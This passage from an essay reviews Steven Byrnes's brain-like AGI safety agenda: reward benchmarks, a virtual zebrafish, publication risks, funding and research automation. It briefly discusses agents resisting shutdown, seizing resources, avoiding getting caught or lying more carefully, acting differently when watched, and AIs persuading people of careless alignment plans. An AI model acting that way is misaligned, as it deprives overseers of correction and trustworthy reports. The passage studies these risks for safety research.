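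Pihlakas trained three standard RL methods, in three versions each, in runs of about a million steps. He compared them with GPT-4o-mini, an agent that moved at random, and one that followed handwritten rules. The table gives average scores on layouts that were new to the learning agents. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Random | Best RL agent | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
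| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Eat enough but not too much | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Balance food and drink | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Share one source of food | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

Agents trained with DQN, one of the three RL methods, were almost perfect at eating as much as possible, and so was GPT-4o-mini. The other two RL methods did much worse. None of the learners did noticeably better than chance at stopping when full. When Pihlakas tested the RL agents on the layout they had trained on, the best one improved to −72.91 on the second task, still far below the handwritten rules. The scoring penalised overeating, so the learners had failed to learn what it rewarded rather than exploited a flaw in it.

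In the sharing task, an agent earned points each time it let the other eat, but the RL agents still didn't learn to share in new layouts. GPT-4o-mini did much better, perhaps because it had learned something about sharing from text. However, Pihlakas could afford only one trial of each task with it.

### Language models that don't stop eating

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and gave language models only numbers. At each step the model chose how much to consume, and a random change then pushed its level up or down. It earned a point for each unit consumed, but when its level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for each unit above or below the target. The researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times each, with 100 steps per run.

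Both models usually kept a single need near its target. With two independent needs, they often managed both well for a while and then pushed one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept raising its dose by 5 units, with a few interruptions. At step 99 it consumed 325 units, which left it nearly 11,000 above the target. It earned 325 points for the dose and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

A model trying to maximise its points wouldn't do this. One possible explanation the researchers suggest is that the model was continuing the pattern in its own recent answers. They give selected examples but no overall failure rate, and both models date from 2024, so the results provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

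Pihlakas hopes that limited needs will give agents less reason to take extreme actions. That seems right for an agent that only wants one meal. But an agent that wants to be sure of having meals for the next thousand years could still benefit from taking over farms and stopping people from turning it off. Limiting each of an agent's needs also doesn't make it care about the needs of others.

None of the systems in these two sets of benchmarks planned with a learned world model, had anyone to deceive, or changed its weights during the tests. Pihlakas plans a harder benchmark in which an agent can gain a better reward at another agent's expense. That benchmark would be much closer to the situation Byrnes worries about, especially if the agent could tell when someone was watching.

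### A curious virtual fish

An experiment on curiosity comes closer to the architecture Byrnes has in mind. Carnegie Mellon University's *What a Virtual Zebrafish Can Teach Us About Autonomous AI* describes a simulated fish made by a team that includes Nayebi. The fish continually updates its world model, and its innate drive depends on how far that model has moved from a fixed model of its natural habitat. It learned to explore much as real larval zebrafish do, and its internal activity predicted activity across their brains, although the researchers hadn't trained it on recordings of the real fish's behavior or brain activity.

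The fish's reward depends on what it has learned, so it isn't behaviorist. But the drive concerns the fish's surroundings, not anyone's feelings, and the fish has nobody to deceive. Researchers could give a similar agent a partner to look after, as Yoshida and Man did, and make it possible to fake the partner's signs of contentment. If the agent learned how to fake them and still fed its partner, that would be much better evidence for Byrnes's plan than any of these experiments provides.

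## How other researchers judge the bet

Few people have published full critiques of Byrnes's choice of problem. Arb Research's 2025 review lists one critique of brain-like AGI safety, by the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, compared with eight of iterative alignment. Most other judgements come from comment threads or from people who share some of Byrnes's assumptions. Byrnes has raised several of the objections himself, including that his research could help people build brain-like AGI.

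### Could the research help people build it?

Byrnes decides what to study by separating two questions about the brain. One is how it learns from rewards, and the other is what it finds rewarding. He thinks progress on the first would help people build brain-like AGI, while progress on the second would mostly help make it safe. His introductory series ends by rating open problems out of five stars for how much he wants people to work on them. He gives five stars to explaining human social instincts, and minus five to working out the details of how the cortex learns.

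People can study how the brain learns without explaining compassion, and vice versa. A researcher can study how rats learn using only something they like, such as cheese, and something they dislike, such as an electric shock. Engineers could likewise develop a brain-like learner using points in a game as the reward, so an explanation of compassion wouldn't save them much time. But to explain where compassion fits in, Byrnes has had to publish a good deal about how he thinks the brain learns and plans.

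He applied the same reasoning to connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect, in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He concluded that better maps would reduce the risk from AI because they would reveal more about the brain's system of motives than about its learning algorithm. His theory holds that genes specify the circuits of the hypothalamus in detail. If so, a map could show what those circuits do, whereas a map of an adult cortex would mostly show the results of learning. He said the most anyone could hope for with such predictions was to do better than chance, and he was optimistic about clearing "that low bar".

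*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a similar distinction. It argues against research aimed at simulating whole brains, but says that connectomics and other work that doesn't try to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm might be exceptions. Its author claims no expertise in neuroscience. The distinction is sensible, but once a map is public, its makers can't control which part of it people study, and a detailed map of the cortex might help someone work out the learning algorithm.

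Byrnes's coworker Seth Herd had a theory of how the brain, which does many things at once, produces one thought after another. At first it was too vague to publish, and later Herd held it back to avoid speeding up AGI. In *My research agenda and work*, Herd now outlines the theory and says it wouldn't have made a difference, because language models have overtaken brain-like approaches. That is a good reason to worry less about publishing it if language models reach AGI first, but a much weaker one if Byrnes is right, since developers would then return to the brain for ideas.

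### Finding mistakes without a system to test

Researchers can often discover that they have misunderstood a language model by running experiments on it. They can't do this with a brain-like AGI, so a mistake in one of Byrnes's plans could go unnoticed for years. Readers such as Herd and the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw have caught some errors by argument alone. Their corrections are evidence that Byrnes listens to criticism, but they don't establish how many errors remain.

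The theory of the brain is easier to check than the plans for AI, because brains already exist. Byrnes's list of open problems includes a research programme called "Is Steve full of crap when he talks about neuroscience?" He says readers should throw out the rest of the series if his claims about the brain are nonsense. When he last revised the list, in January 2026, he knew of no careful, well-researched analysis of those claims.

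Even so, he gives this programme only three stars. He took off one because he is confident that he is broadly right, though he admits he can't justify that confidence, and another because parts of the checking would come uncomfortably close to working out how the cortex learns. His caution about publication makes his theory harder to test, because a sceptic who wanted to know whether the cortex learns from scratch would have to study how it learns, which he wants people to leave alone.

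Byrnes probably overstates how much the rest of the series depends on the neuroscience. His argument that simple rewards teach an agent to avoid getting caught is about reinforcement learning, and it could be right even if he has misunderstood the hypothalamus. The plan to copy human social instincts depends on the neuroscience far more. If those instincts work differently than he thinks, programmers following his account could build an AI that lacks whatever makes people kind.

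Two other items on Byrnes's list could partly make up for the missing experiments. One is a secure, easy-to-use sandbox, an isolated computer environment where a newly started AGI could learn without internet access. He gives it three stars, partly because he doesn't know much about the subject. The other, which he gives five stars, is to prove anything at all about what the entries in a learned world model mean. With such a proof, people could learn what an AGI was trying to do without having to trust its behaviour, though Byrnes concedes that the proof may be impossible.

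### One person's synthesis

Byrnes knew almost no neuroscience in 2019. He has since built a theory that covers the cortex, dopamine, social feelings and much else, and few people have the expertise to check all of it. He isn't looking to hire or supervise anyone, but he is happy to collaborate. He says there isn't really a place where people interested in brain-like AGI safety gather, and he isn't sure there should be one, because the subject overlaps so much with other work on AI safety.

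The field depends on one person, Byrnes, for its judgement as well as its labour. In a 2022 comment, he said he could vividly picture researchers building AGI by the brain-like route, and that when he tried to picture other routes, he could only imagine researchers ending up on that one. By late 2026 many people could picture another route, but his forecast about language models has changed less than the evidence has.

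Herd reviewed six sources of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks, and estimated that their combined effect on researchers' beliefs is large, even for careful people who try to correct for it. The estimate applies to optimists and pessimists alike, so it doesn't count against Byrnes in particular. But unlike a large research community, a field of five people may not have members with opposing biases who check each other's work.

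Some of Byrnes's ideas have begun to spread. Neuroscientists at the Broad Institute, including two who led one of the mouse cell atlases, have proposed that the brain is divided into a "learning subsystem" and a "steering subsystem". They suggest that the first grows by repeating similar modules and the second by adding specialised parts. Their endorsement is valuable because they know the data far better than Byrnes does, but it isn't an independent test of his ideas, since they are explaining the same cell counts he cites.

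The question of what to reward also interests more researchers than the theory of the brain does. Arb Research lists two of Byrnes's posts under the safety of reinforcement learning, where it counts 20 to 70 people. Herd, who expects an extended language model to come first, thinks much of Byrnes's analysis also applies to language models that have more reinforcement learning and can direct their own learning. If Byrnes stopped working, others could probably continue the research on reward functions, but the attempt to derive a reward function from human social instincts would be much more likely to stall.

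### Will AI do the research first?

Future AI might do all this research much faster than people can. Arb Research reports that the leaders of three big AI companies have given dates between mid-2027 and 2035 for fully automating AI research. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down.

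Suppose five people work on brain-like AGI safety for five years, or 25 person-years. If AI could then do as much research in a year as 10,000 people, it could match that work in about 22 hours. On these invented numbers, the human effort would bring the solution forward by less than a day, which is a strong objection to work whose only benefit is getting an answer sooner.

Byrnes's main reply is that language models won't be able to solve the problem. If he is right, the first AI that can solve it might itself be a brain-like AGI, and people would need a solution before they could trust it to find one. He has also had little success using language models in his own research. At the end of 2025 he showed them nearly all his finished drafts to find mistakes and unexplained jargon, and said their advice was usually bad but sometimes useful. He didn't use them to help work out new ideas. But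 the models have improved enormously in the year since then.

Even very capable models might be poor at safety research. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Herd worries that AIs could produce what the researcher John Wentworth calls "slop", an elaborate but careless plan for aligning their successors, and convince people that it will work. Herd thinks this may be especially relevant if brain-like AGI overtakes language models, as Byrnes predicts. The language models would then be planning for a kind of AI very different from themselves, and nobody could quickly test the plan.

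Herd also thinks that building detailed models of how a future AI will work may be hard to automate, and that developers may neglect this work when time is short. That may be true, but researchers tend to make such claims about their own speciality, and recent advances in AI have proved several of them wrong. A stronger reason to do some of the work now is that people will have to judge what the AIs produce. Someone who already understands why a penalty for lying teaches an agent to lie more carefully is less likely to accept a plan that relies on such a penalty.

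Automation also changes which work is worth doing first. AI could rewrite a theoretical argument in minutes, but it would still have to wait for mice to grow up and for microscopes to scan their brains. Experiments that take years therefore keep more of their value than essays do. So does work that influences decisions made before AI can do the research, such as whether a company starts building a brain-like agent.

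### Mapping the brain's motives

The best-known supporter of Byrnes's approach to the brain is Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, a non-profit that starts focused scientific projects. In Asterisk, Marblestone agreed with Byrnes that some of the most relevant insights for alignment will come from studying how the steering system teaches the learner. He also reads Byrnes's drafts and discusses ideas with him, so he isn't a detached observer.

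Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, turn this view into a proposal. They point out that neuroscientists haven't mapped the complete reward circuitry of any mammal. Researchers have used electron microscopes to map pieces of cortex of about a cubic millimetre, but these leave out the deep structures that drive animals to bond, play and look after their young. Mapping a whole mammalian brain will require new and more robust technology. Both men have a professional interest in the proposal, since Convergent Research helped to launch E11 Bio, the brain-mapping organisation that Payne leads.

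Their proposal answers two of the objections better than Byrnes can by himself. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would let other scientists check his claims and would be useful even to those who rejected his theory. It would also shift attention away from the cortex, the part he thinks more dangerous to understand. However, a wiring map shows which cells connect but not what they do, so researchers would still need experiments like those that switched drives on and off in mice. They may also learn little about pride or the wish for approval from a mouse's brain.

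Marblestone and Payne also contributed to a broader plan, the 2024 roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* by Patrick Mineault and colleagues. It starts from the observation that people cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore the world fairly safely and cooperate. It then assesses seven ways in which neuroscience might give AI the same qualities:

- copying how the senses represent the world, so that small changes to an image don't fool an AI
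- building virtual animals with simulated brains and bodies
- simulating brains in biological detail
- designing AI around theories of how the mind is organised
- training AI systems on recordings of brain activity
- working out what goals the brain's learning serves
- using neuroscientists' methods to understand the inside of AI systems

The roadmap recommends much larger recordings of brain activity and cheaper wiring maps, among other things. Byrnes added it to his list of related work in February 2025, but its priorities are clearly different from his. Only the sixth approach is close to his top priority. Several of the others are meant to improve the kinds of AI companies already build, which makes them easier to test but less relevant to an agent that learns its desires from reward. Some would also involve learning how the brain computes and learns, which is where Byrnes sees the most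 danger.

### Who pays for it

Byrnes cites an estimate that the world spent about $150 million a year on AGI safety as of 2024, including the safety teams at AI companies. He guesses that well under 1% of that goes to technical alignment research unrelated to language models, which would be less than $1.5 million. He still thinks funders and people with good ideas in this area have a decent chance of finding each other.

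He advises them to look for funders who care about AGI safety for its own sake. Early on, he looked for a project that would both help with safety and satisfy an ordinary science funder, but he found the compromise much worse than people had warned him. He thinks he achieved more by blogging in the little free time he had alongside a full-time job and two young children than he would have by working all day on the best such project he could find.

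Astera, which funds Byrnes, now supports Herd too. Herd is using the money partly to write about continual learning with the research group Aether. Astera's support lets both of them pursue unfashionable ideas, but the field could lose most of its paid staff if Astera stopped funding them. Astera has also run a laboratory called Obelisk that tries to develop AI from ideas in neuroscience. Byrnes therefore has a chance to influence people who might build what he is preparing for, but his worry about speeding them up is also less hypothetical.

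### Byrnes's own verdict

In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes gives another reason he finds neuroscience so much easier than alignment. His open questions in neuroscience are small gaps among things he thinks he understands, and alignment doesn't feel like that yet. To keep his spirits up in 2025, he kept a list of things he had learned since the year before. The list grew long, and he described himself at the end of the year as still in the mud, but in "a noticeably different part" of it.

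He also spent part of that year trying to understand why so many alignment researchers are more optimistic than he is. Some of them give humanity at least a 50% chance of surviving superintelligence. The two *Foom & Doom* posts resulted from this effort. He also started a third post, about a world with many competing AGIs, but gave it up with many notes and much confusion.

Byrnes wrote that people in the field often think each other's projects are harmful. He joked that the two sides aren't really in the same position because he is right and the others are wrong, adding "nervous laughter". One reader replied that Byrnes's work didn't make things worse, but that Byrnes might reasonably think the reader's own work did. Byrnes said his first instinct was to cheer the reader on, but he suspected this was tribal loyalty, and his considered opinion was that he had no idea. He ended his plans for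 2026 by inviting anyone who thought he should spend his time differently to make the case to him.
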